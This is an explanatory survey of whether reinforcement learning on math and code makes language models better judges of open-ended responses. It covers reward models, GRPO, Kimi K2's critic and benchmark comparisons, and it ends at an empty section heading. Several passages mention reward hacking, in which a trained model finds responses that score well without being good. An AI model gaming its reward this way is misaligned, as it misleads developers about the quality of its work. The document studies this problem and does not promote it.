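# Whether reasoning training on math and code transfers to judging open-ended responses

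## Judges, reasoning training and what transfer would mean

Large language models increasingly grade answers written by other large language models. Researchers call a model that does this a judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers use judges at every stage of development, to supply a reward or a check while a model trains and while it is in use, and to score the finished model on benchmarks. Developers rely on judges because human grading is slow and expensive, but a judge's mistakes then affect the models they train or rank with it.

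Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models on math and programming problems, where a short program can mark an answer right or wrong. This training has made models much better at solving such problems. It is less clear whether it also makes them better judges, especially of open-ended responses that no program can mark, such as advice, essays and ordinary conversation. Transfer here means that training on checkable problems improves a model's ability to judge those open-ended responses.

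### Judges and reward models

A judge reads a prompt and one or more responses, and either picks the better response or gives a score. Suppose a user asks what a coat cost originally if it costs $40 after a 20% discount. One response gives $50 and the other gives $48. The judge can settle the matter by arithmetic: 80% of $50 is $40, while 80% of $48 is $38.40. (The second response added 20% to the sale price, a common slip.)

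Suppose a user writes that a close friend forgot her birthday, and asks whether to bring it up. One response suggests waiting a few days and then mentioning it lightly. The other lays out a five-step plan for an honest conversation, with sample sentences. A judge could give reasons for picking either, but no calculation would show that the pick was wrong. The closest thing to a correct verdict is to pick the response that this user, or most users, would prefer.

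Both examples are pairwise, since the judge sees two responses at once. A pointwise judge sees a single response and gives it a number, such as a score from 0 to 10. Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, which means the verdict can change when the two responses swap places. Some studies therefore report position-consistent accuracy, which shows the judge each pair in both orders and gives credit only when it is right both times. Random guessing scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but 25% on this measure, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. A score in the 30s is therefore poor but better than chance.

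A reward model is a model whose judgments are used to train another model. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides reward models into two families, scalar and generative. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Developers usually build one by putting a classifier on top of a language model and training it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. *RM-R1* describes scalar models as often effective but opaque, and the reasoning of earlier generative models as often superficial. A habit of long reasoning could most directly help generative models, because only they write anything before deciding.

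### How reasoning training works

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method follows reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a checking function. For a prompt x and a response y, the function v(x, y) returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average of v(x, y) − β · KL, where the KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets the penalty for drifting. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it.

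The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, GRPO, that compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the checker marks them all. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the reward for correctness.

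DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying this procedure to a base model without first showing it worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer during training, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. A reasoning model is one that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers, either through RLVR or by imitating another model that does this.

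Reasoning training started with math and code because their answers are easy to check. A script can compare a final number with the stored solution or run a program against test cases. The first RLVR experiments in *Tulu 3* used school and competition math, along with instructions that a script can check for compliance, and left more complex checkers to later work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, games, and factual questions that a database lookup can settle. It also notes that an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests.

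Guo and colleagues also preferred rules because they observed that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, in which the model being trained finds responses that score well without being good. They said that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing. They did use learned reward models for general prompts, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage, because more steps risked reward hacking. A better judge of open-ended responses would reduce these problems, which is much of the practical reason to study transfer.

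Reasoning distillation is a cheaper way to build a reasoning model. A developer collects responses from a strong reasoning model, keeps the good ones, and trains another model to reproduce them, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek used this method to make six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these models outperformed the small models it had tried training directly with reinforcement learning.

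The distillation data went beyond math and code, however. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, lists 804,745 examples, of which 395,285 are math and 211,129 are code. Another 177,812, or 22%, are general examples such as creative writing, role-play and open-ended questions. If a distilled model is a better judge of essays, these general examples are one possible reason.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended responses

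A task is checkable if a rule, a test or a reference answer can mark responses right or wrong. A response is open-ended if its quality can't be checked this way, so human preference is the standard, if there is one. *CompassVerifier* (2025) similarly distinguishes objective judgment, which has a ground truth, from subjective judgment, which typically has none. But it also says a subjective judge may have to detect faulty reasoning steps, so the two categories are not fully separate.

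A single response often contains both facts that can be checked and choices that require judgment. For example, a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A good answer says that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of the blood pressure drug and that the combination can strain the kidneys, both of which a reference work can confirm. The answer also involves choices that no reference work settles, such as whether to open with the warning or with reassurance, how much to say about rare complications, if anything, and whether to sound like a leaflet or like a pharmacist talking to a customer. Two responses with the same facts may differ a great deal in how well they serve an anxious reader.

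Researchers who sort prompts into two bins run into this difficulty. The instructions for RM-R1, for example, assign questions that need domain knowledge to "reasoning" and safety questions or general requests for help to "chat", and the ibuprofen question fits both descriptions. The sorting affects how to interpret results, because a judge that gets better at catching factual errors will score higher on many "chat" items even if its sense of tone and tact is unchanged.

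### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of whether "reasoning helps judging" tend to run together three different claims:

- (a) A reasoning model, used as it comes, judges open-ended responses better than its non-reasoning twin.
- (b) Reasoning learned on math and code gives a better starting point for training a judge.
- (c) The same training method, applied to preference data, improves the judging of open-ended responses.

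Claims (a) and (b) are about transfer. Claim (c) is about new training on the target task.

Studies of (a) differ in what they hold fixed. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) both use small Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, and compare the two modes as judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* concludes that problem-solving skills carry over to judgment, but the design supports a narrower conclusion. Both modes run on the same model, with whatever reasoning training it received, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning when judging. Measuring the effect of the training itself requires comparing models that differ in their training, as Whitehouse and colleagues do with ordinary Llama models and versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

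Claim (b) can be true even when (a) is false. A reasoning model may judge badly at first because it has not practiced judging, yet learn faster or end up better than an ordinary model once trained to judge. Conversely, a reasoning model may start out ahead but lose its lead after a few thousand training examples. Testing (b) means giving a reasoning model and an ordinary one the same judge training and comparing the results.

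Work on (c) applies RLVR methods to judging. The judges J1, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM all learn by reinforcement learning, with rewards for agreeing with a preference label. A program can check that agreement, so the reward is "verifiable" in the same technical sense as for a math problem. About 17,000 of J1's 22,000 training pairs start from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real user requests, so J1 trains on the kind of material it later judges. The shared vocabulary makes its success sound like transfer, but that success is good evidence for the training method and does not by itself show whether anything learned from math carried over.

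Writing open-ended responses is a separate skill from judging them. Guo and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 before and after its first stage of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. The changes on two benchmarks of general helpfulness were small and in opposite directions. AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that this training had limited influence on benchmarks of user preference. The finding is about the model's writing, and people can be better critics than authors, so it does not settle how well the model would judge responses.

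### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares two models that started from the same base model, so that reasoning training is the only difference. Off-the-shelf pairs often fall short. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the two make a close pair. The 8-billion version started from Llama-3.1-8B but is usually compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had additional training to follow instructions. The 7-billion Qwen version started from a model already specialised in math. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the distilled Llamas as sharing J1's base models, which is accurate for the 70-billion model but only roughly so for the 8-billion one.

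The test must also score checkable and open-ended items separately. If half of a test set is math and a judge improves from 70% to 80% on that half but stays at 70% on the open-ended half, its overall score rises by five points. Someone who saw only the average might mistake this for a general improvement in judgment.

Finally, readers need to know which of three kinds of label a study uses. Human-vote labels record which response a person chose. Constructed labels follow from how the researchers made the pair. For J1's open-ended pairs, a language model wrote a distorted version of the user's request and then answered it, and that answer counts as the worse one. A judge can get such a pair right by noticing that one response is slightly off the question, which is closer to a checkable matter than to a matter of taste. The third kind of label comes from another model. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu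 and colleagues, 2025) trains on a dataset called JudgeLM, whose gold labels come from GPT-4, so high agreement there means agreement with GPT-4, including its errors. It also tests on PandaLM, where people supplied the labels.

Five test sets recur in this literature. Whitehouse and colleagues use all of them except RMB, which appears in the evaluation of RM-R1.

- RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories: chat, a harder chat set, safety and reasoning.
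- RM-Bench, with about 4,000 items, tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style.
- RMB tests reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness across a range of everyday requests.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines 10,200 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, with 12,700 pairs from checkable benchmarks.
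- JudgeBench contains difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding; the commonly used portion has 350 pairs, all with responses from GPT-4o.

PPE comes closest to what a test of transfer requires, because it reports separate scores for human votes and checkable items. JudgeBench has no category for advice, essays or conversation, so a gain on it is evidence only about judging checkable responses.

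## Arguments for and against expecting transfer

Scoring checkable and open-ended items separately matters because the main arguments about transfer imply different results. Under one argument, reasoning training improves judging on both kinds of item. Under others, it improves judging only on checkable items, or even worsens it on open-ended ones.

### The case from general habits

The argument for transfer has three premises:

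1. RLVR strengthens habits such as breaking a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and revising.
2. Good judging uses the same habits.
3. A model that acquires these habits on math and code will also use them well on other material.

If all three hold, training on math should help a model judge essays and advice too.

R1-Zero checked its own work more often as training went on, which is decent evidence for the first premise. The second is plausible. Suppose a user asks for a toast for her sister's wedding, under two minutes, with no mention of the groom's first marriage. A careful judge comparing two toasts would list the requirements, estimate how long each toast takes to read aloud, and check both for references to the first marriage, whereas a hasty judge might just pick the funnier one. The careful judge might drop its early favorite after noticing a joke about being "second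 time lucky".

The third premise is the doubtful one. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but to check whether a joke will hurt someone, it has to imagine how she will hear it. Although both are called "checking", a model could get much better at the first without improving at the second. The habits learned in training can also do harm. In its analysis of individual cases, *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes judges that went wrong because their reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. A judge that scores a toast on nine criteria may give too little weight to the two that the user cares about.

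If the argument is right, a reasoning model should do better on open-ended pairs even when both responses are factually sound. It should also do better on pairs of responses to math problems it can't solve, because it could still notice a faulty step in one of the responses.

### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, built a training method around this expectation. Its model Kimi K2 answers without a long chain of thought. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot trained K2 by reinforcement learning on many checkable tasks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it had K2 act as its own judge, or "critic". The procedure works as follows:

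- Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trains K2 on public and in-house preference data, so that it starts out as a competent judge.
- K2 then writes several responses to a general prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics state the company's general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team writes others for particular kinds of instruction.
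- K2 also attempts checkable tasks, and Moonshot uses those attempts to keep updating the critic throughout training.

The report calls the last step transfer learning, and claims that progress on checkable tasks improves the critic's judgment on tasks with no explicit reward. Kimi's announcement of the model describes the step as "using verifiable rewards to improve the estimation of non-verifiable rewards".

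K2 does write well by the usual measures. Its win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0 was 85.0%, against 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3-0324. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 user votes. But these results measure K2's writing rather than how well its critic judges responses. They also don't include a version of K2 whose critic stayed fixed, so the preference data or the rubrics could explain them just as well as the updates to the critic.

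Even if updating the critic helps, general reasoning habits might not be the reason. K2's responses change as it trains, so a fixed critic would have to judge increasingly unfamiliar text. Moonshot says one purpose of the updates is to keep the critic accurate on the latest version of the model. The critic also learns from evaluating attempts at checkable tasks, not only from solving them, and judging math is more similar to judging essays than solving math is.

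Moonshot's next report, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), adds little evidence about transfer. It describes generative reward models that assess coding agents and search agents as well as chat, on qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking. The description of these reward models does not repeat the claim that checkable tasks improve the critic's subjective judgment. Moonshot may have dropped that step, or kept it without describing it again.

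### Solving the problem and comparing

A model judging responses to a math problem can work out the answer and check which response matches it. RLVR makes models better at working out answers, so it should make them better judges of math. An open-ended prompt has no single correct answer to work out, so on this argument RLVR would not make models better at judging open-ended responses.

A small calculation shows how large such an improvement could be. Suppose that exactly one of two responses is right, that the judge solves the problem with probability s, and that it guesses when it fails. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. If training raises s from 0.5 to 0.8, accuracy rises from 75% to 90%. The judge gains 15 points on math although nothing has changed in how it weighs one response against another. (A judge that fails may do worse than guess. If it adds 20% to the coat's sale price, it will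 confidently pick the response that made the same mistake.)

One argument for expecting transfer is that a judge can draft its own answer to an open-ended prompt and compare the responses with it. But the draft is a poor answer key. If a math problem asks for the price of a coat, a response that differs from the correct price is wrong, whereas advice about a forgotten birthday may differ from the judge's draft and be better. A judge that relied on its draft would tend to favor responses that resemble its own writing.

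A better reply is that many everyday requests contain checkable parts, as the ibuprofen question does. The argument is therefore consistent with some gain on open-ended test sets, depending on how much the two responses differ in checkable content. The gain should be large for math, moderate for a question about tax rules, and close to zero for two condolence notes that contain no factual claims.

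The results in *Reasoning Is Not Free* mostly fit the view that reasoning helps judges most on questions with right answers. The gains were largest in math and coding, with little or no gain in safety and knowledge. The knowledge result is slightly puzzling because knowledge questions also have right answers. A likely explanation is that a longer chain of thought seldom changes whether a judge can recall a fact.

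Testing the judge on pairs of answers to math problems it can't solve would help to decide between this argument and the one from general habits. If reasoning training improves judging only on problems that the model has learned to solve, then its ability to solve them explains the gain. An improvement on problems it still can't solve would suggest that the model has also become better at examining others' work.

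### Rewarding only correctness

If the solve-and-compare argument is right, reasoning training should not help a model judge purely open-ended pairs. Another argument is that it makes the model a worse judge of them. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a clear, friendly solution earns the same reward as a rambling one if both reach the right number. According to this argument, the model learns over many updates to treat correctness as the whole of quality, so when it later serves as a judge, it gives too little weight to tact, tone and brevity.

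Suppose a user writes that her cat has died of kidney failure and asks whether she should have noticed sooner. One response accurately lists the early signs, including thirst and weight loss. The other says the signs are easy to miss and she clearly looked after him well. The first is more informative, and a judge that scored responses mainly on correctness would probably choose it, but most people in her position would probably prefer the second.

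A reward that ignores tone does not necessarily train a model to undervalue it. If a polite answer and a curt one are both right, they receive the same advantage in GRPO, so the reward does not directly favor either. The model could therefore keep whatever sense of tone it had before training.

Something more has to happen for training to cause harm. Perhaps a model trained on math fills its chain of thought with what it has learned to look for, such as errors and omissions, and then bases its verdict on what it has written. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a similar explanation called "reasoning mismatch," in which the model applies mathematical styles of analysis to questions about people.

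Developers can also tell a judge what to value, as Moonshot does with its rubrics. This should reduce the problem but may not remove it. Moonshot makes some of K2's rubrics mandatory, but the critic can weigh the others against its existing preferences, and if the argument is right, training has distorted those preferences.

More attention to correctness would sometimes help, too. Many weak judges overrate fluent responses that contain mistakes. If the argument is right, a reasoning judge should do better on pairs that include such a response and worse on pairs like the one about the cat. These effects could cancel out in an average, so the judge's score could barely change even if the way it decides had changed a lot.

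### Evidence from models' own answers

Experiments on what models write offer some indirect evidence. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and another by reasoning distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. They then tested the models on three groups of four benchmarks each.

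| Average accuracy (%) | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, factuality) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(For reinforcement learning on other reasoning, the published table prints an average of 60.0, but the four scores in that row average 51.0.)

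Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved reasoning outside math. On the non-reasoning tests, reinforcement learning raised the average by 7.5 points, while imitation cut it by more than half. Huan and colleagues also examined which words became more likely in the models' solutions to math problems after training. With reinforcement learning, these were mainly logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation also made many words unrelated to the task more likely. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning on math strengthens general habits of argument, though the word counts come only from math problems.

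The non-reasoning gain is less broad than the average suggests. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with a Transferability Index. They divide each gain by the base model's score, average the results within a group of tests, divide that average by the same average for math, and multiply by 100. The model trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 29.3 on non-reasoning tests, so its average relative gain there was 29.3% as large as in math.

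Most of that comes from CoQA, a test in which the model answers questions in a conversation about a passage. Accuracy there rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. A base model that scores only 10% may be failing partly because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and training could fix that without improving its understanding. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

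All twelve benchmarks count correct answers, so none of them measures the quality of essays or advice. The experiment supports the claim that skills learned on math carry over to other tasks with right answers. DeepSeek's own scores for R1 before and after reasoning training are closer to the open-ended case, and they are less encouraging because the training had little effect on benchmarks of general helpfulness.

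Some comparisons of judges use distilled models, which learn by imitation. Given the poor result for imitation, if a distilled judge does badly, the cause could be the imitation and not the reasoning it was meant to teach. Huan and colleagues also found poor results for imitation when they surveyed more than 20 existing reasoning models, although those models differ in many other ways. DeepSeek's distilled models may be less affected than the one in the experiment, which was trained only on math, because they were also trained on general examples.

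Writing and judging are separate skills, so these results could understate or overstate transfer to judging. A habit of careful comparison might help a model judge two eulogies even if its own eulogies stay flat. Training can also lead a model to put headings and bullet points in every reply, which may annoy readers but hardly matters when the model only has to name the better response. Conversely, a model may write better because it makes fewer careless mistakes, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

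### How noisy labels hide real gains

Direct tests of judging avoid these problems, but their labels can be unreliable for open-ended responses. *Reasoning Is Not Free*, for example, counts a judge as accurate when its verdict matches the label on the pair. That label is nearly always right for a math problem, but for an open-ended pair it may record the vote of one person, who may have been rushed or had unusual taste.

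Suppose that one response in each pair is truly better, and that the label picks it with probability q, whichever of the two it is. The judge picks it with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. The judge then matches the label in two cases. Both are right, with probability aq, or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − q). Adding these gives the expected score:

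score = (1 − q) + a(2q − 1)

For example, if q = 0.75, a judge with a true accuracy of 70% scores 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65%, so a real gain of 10 points shows up as 5. A perfect judge would score 75%.

| Label accuracy (q) | Score if a = 70% | Score if a = 80% | Measured gain | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 100% |
| 90% | 66% | 74% | 8 points | 90% |
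| 75% | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 75% |
| 60% | 54% | 56% | 2 points | 60% |

A judge that improved equally on math and advice would therefore appear to have improved much more on math. Someone who saw a gain of 10 points on math and 5 on advice might conclude that only half of the benefit transferred, when all of it did.

Smaller gains are also harder to tell from chance. Suppose researchers compare two judges on 500 pairs labeled by human votes, and the judges disagree on 30% of them. A measured gain of 5 points then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. With the 10,200 human preference pairs in PPE, the interval would be about 4 to 6 points. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

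A small measured gain is thus weak evidence against transfer, but it isn't evidence for transfer either. If the true gain is zero, the expected measured gain is zero whatever the value of q. Noise also shrinks measured losses, so the formula can support the case against transfer too. If a reasoning judge scores 3 points lower than an ordinary one and q is 0.75, the best estimate is that it is 6 points worse.

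The formula assumes that one response is truly better, which is questionable for matters of taste. Defining the better response as the one most people would choose avoids this problem, and makes q the chance that a randomly chosen voter agrees with the majority. This chance varies from pair to pair. A judge's improvement is easy to see where people split 90 to 10, but only a tenth of it shows up in the score where they split 55 to 45. If careful reasoning helps mostly with close calls, scores based on human votes won't show most of the benefit.

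The assumption that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the voters' is probably the least realistic, because the same things can mislead people and models. For example, if voters picked the worse response in 25 of 100 pairs because it was longer, an ordinary judge might make the same mistake on 15 of those pairs and a reasoning judge on only 5. If the two judges do equally well on the other 75 pairs, the reasoning judge ranks ten more pairs correctly but scores ten points lower, because the score measures agreement with the voters.

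## Reasoning models used as judges without further training

Claim (a) is the easiest of the three to test. It says that a reasoning model, without further training, judges open-ended responses better than its non-reasoning counterpart. Researchers have both models judge the same pairs of responses and compare their scores. The reasoning model usually does better on pairs whose labels can be checked, sometimes by a wide margin. On pairs labeled by human opinion, the differences are smaller and sometimes favor the non-reasoning model. The largest such test found almost no difference between two closely matched models.

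### Human votes and checkable answers

In July 2025, Whitehouse and colleagues published scores for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in December 2024, and for the version DeepSeek distilled from R1 a month later. They also tested a pair with 8 billion parameters. They did not train any of the four models as judges.

| Accuracy (%) | 8B Instruct | 8B distilled | 70B Instruct | 70B distilled |
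|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 56.4 | 59.4 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| PPE Correctness (checkable) | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 73.7 | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 80.8 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.5 | 48.6 | 46.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 40.9 | 52.2 | 54.6 |

(The last two rows give position-consistent accuracy, so guessing scores 25%. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs and tests whether a judge notices that a response breaks a stated constraint, such as a word limit.)

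At 70B, the distilled model gained 5.4 points on checkable pairs and 0.2 on human votes. The second figure is fairly precise. If the two judges disagree on 30% of the 10,200 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 1. Noisy labels don't easily explain the contrast either. The full DeepSeek-R1 agrees with 68.0% of the votes, so under the noise formula above, voters must pick the better response at least 68% of the time. A true gain of 5.4 points would then show up as a gain of at least 1.9. (The formula assumes that judges and voters make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful.)

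The 8B results look much more like transfer, with gains of 3.0 points on votes and 3.7 on checkable pairs. But the two 8B models are less closely matched than the 70B pair, and the 8B Instruct model is an inconsistent judge. On JudgeBench, it is right 67.4% of the time with the responses in one order and 42.3% in the other. Almost any training that made it more consistent could raise both scores.

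The largest gains at both model sizes came on RM-Bench, where a judge has to notice a small difference in content regardless of style. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes a model check more carefully for errors.

JudgeBench doesn't fit the pattern, since its pairs are checkable and both distilled models scored lower on it. The drops are about nine and six pairs out of 350, which could easily be chance. The test settings may also have lowered the distilled models' scores. Whitehouse and colleagues capped the output at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their own trained judges write about 500 tokens, but a model distilled from R1 can write thousands on a hard problem, and a judge that reaches the cap before finishing never gives a verdict. This would lower scores most on JudgeBench, because its problems are hard and a judge gets credit only for being right in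 both orders of the pair.

The result on human votes is also harder to interpret because the models were distilled. If the general examples in their training data helped them match human votes, the math and code did even less than the score would indicate. If learning to imitate another model instead erased some of what Llama had learned about users' preferences, that loss could hide a real benefit from reasoning.

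Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, tested four other pairs of open models, with both models in each pair coming from the same base model or series. Two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the non-reasoning model's score first.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HelpSteer2 subset | LLMBar | BiasBench |
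|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 84.2 → 80.5 | 78.2 → 73.6 | 76.5 → 79.0 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 89.3 → 91.1 | 60.4 → 79.8 | 71.1 → 76.5 | 67.7 → 79.3 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct → Thinking | 89.9 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 72.8 → 78.1 | 59.3 → 83.1 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct → Thinking | 89.0 → 92.9 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 75.9 → 77.9 | 64.6 → 77.6 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

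On JudgeBench, three of the four reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts, with QwQ ahead by 19 points. The distilled Llamas' losses are therefore more likely to come from distillation or the test settings than from reasoning itself. Huang and colleagues trace the loss of the fourth model, R1, to the knowledge questions and suggest that R1 is more prone to inventing facts.

The HelpSteer2 column reflects human opinion most closely, because people rated each response in that dataset for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Huang and colleagues picked pairs in which one response is better overall and the other is better on one of these five qualities. Three reasoning models agreed with the overall label 2 to 5 points more often than their non-reasoning counterparts did, but R1 agreed almost 5 points less often than its counterpart.

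These labels are a poor substitute for a person's choice. In the example Huang and colleagues give, the overall score is the sum of the five ratings. A one-line Facebook ad for a house in Seattle wins by 10 to 8, although it scores 0 for both helpfulness and correctness and its rival scores 2 and 1. A judge that preferred the more helpful ad would be marked wrong.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied how easily irrelevant cues sway a judge, but they also recorded accuracy before adding any cue. On four sets of preference pairs, averaged over three of their experiments, R1 scored 72% and DeepSeek-V3 70%. The distilled 70B Llama scored 67% and the original 72%. They describe the preference labels as human, which calls for some caution. One set, Py-DPO, consists of Python coding tasks, and in another, Orca-DPO, the "preferred" response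 is the one from the stronger model.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of training on math and code. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but DeepSeek then trained each one differently, and R1's training included some with learned reward models on general prompts. Differences like these could account for a gain or loss of 5 points on HelpSteer2.

### Simple comparisons and open-ended ones

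*Reasoning Is Not Free* (ICML 2026) avoids comparing models with different training by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. It tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It reports large gains in math and coding but "limited or even negative gains on simpler evaluations". Readers could easily take "simpler" to mean open-ended.

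The paper's analysis of individual cases suggests otherwise. It describes three patterns:

- Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, for instance by checking intermediate steps or reconciling several criteria.
- Reasoning is mostly redundant when surface cues already show which response is better.
- Reasoning can hurt when it widens the evaluation to things that don't matter.

The paper gives factual recall and short question answering as examples of tasks where reasoning changes little. Those tasks are both simple and checkable, whereas open-ended comparisons can be simple or hard. Choosing between two responses to a request for help with a cover letter is easy if one of them insults the user, but choosing between two thoughtful letters to a grieving friend is hard. A finding about factual recall is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with that harder kind of comparison.

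Safety and knowledge, the weak categories in the paper's main results, don't fill this gap, because knowledge questions have right answers and a safety verdict often depends on a policy about what a model should refuse.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* also trained a router, a small program that reads each pair and decides whether the judge should reason about it. On pairs like those in its training data, the router matched and often beat a judge that always reasons, at about half the cost. It could beat that judge only by skipping reasoning on pairs where reasoning leads to a worse verdict, so a program can identify some of those pairs from the text alone.

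*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also compared models with reasoning turned on and off, using smaller Qwen3 models, and reached a conclusion more favorable to reasoning. The models judged each RewardBench pair of responses in both orders.

| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
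| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

On ordinary chat, reasoning adds 19 points for the smallest model and only 1 for the largest, which already scores 95% without it. The easy chat pairs resemble the simple cases in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, except that their prompts are open-ended. That paper also found that larger models gain less from choosing between judging with and without reasoning.

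*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested its judges without the written explanation they normally give before a verdict. On its harder test set, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved slightly. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it measures the effect of writing out reasons rather than the effect of reasoning training.

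The 18.7-point gain on Chat Hard is the best evidence for claim (a) in the Qwen3 comparison. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* describes this category as full of subtle trade-offs and ambiguous responses. It also says that Chat Hard shows the largest gap between the two modes, but its own table has a larger gap on Reasoning at every model size.

RewardBench takes most of its Chat Hard pairs from LLMBar, where one response does what the user asked and the other strays from the request, though it often looks more polished. A judge can identify the worse response by checking both against the request. This skill is useful for judging advice or essays, but it relies less on taste.

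The gain also shrinks in stronger models. Huang and colleagues report that Chat Hard accuracy rose from 76.1% with Qwen2.5-32B to 80.8% with QwQ, but fell from 85.1% with DeepSeek-V3 to 81.6% with R1. The 4B Qwen3 model, QwQ and R1 all score near 80%, so much of the small model's gain may come from catching up with judges that were already competent.

On safety, a written rubric helped more than reasoning did. Without reasoning, the rubric raised the 4B model's score from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning without the rubric raised it to 87.7%. The 1.7B model showed the same pattern, but the rubric made the 0.6B model slightly worse. The rubrics provide a policy that a judge can't work out by thinking longer about the two responses. They specify what a proper refusal contains and penalize refusing harmless requests.

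### Missed instructions and surface appeal

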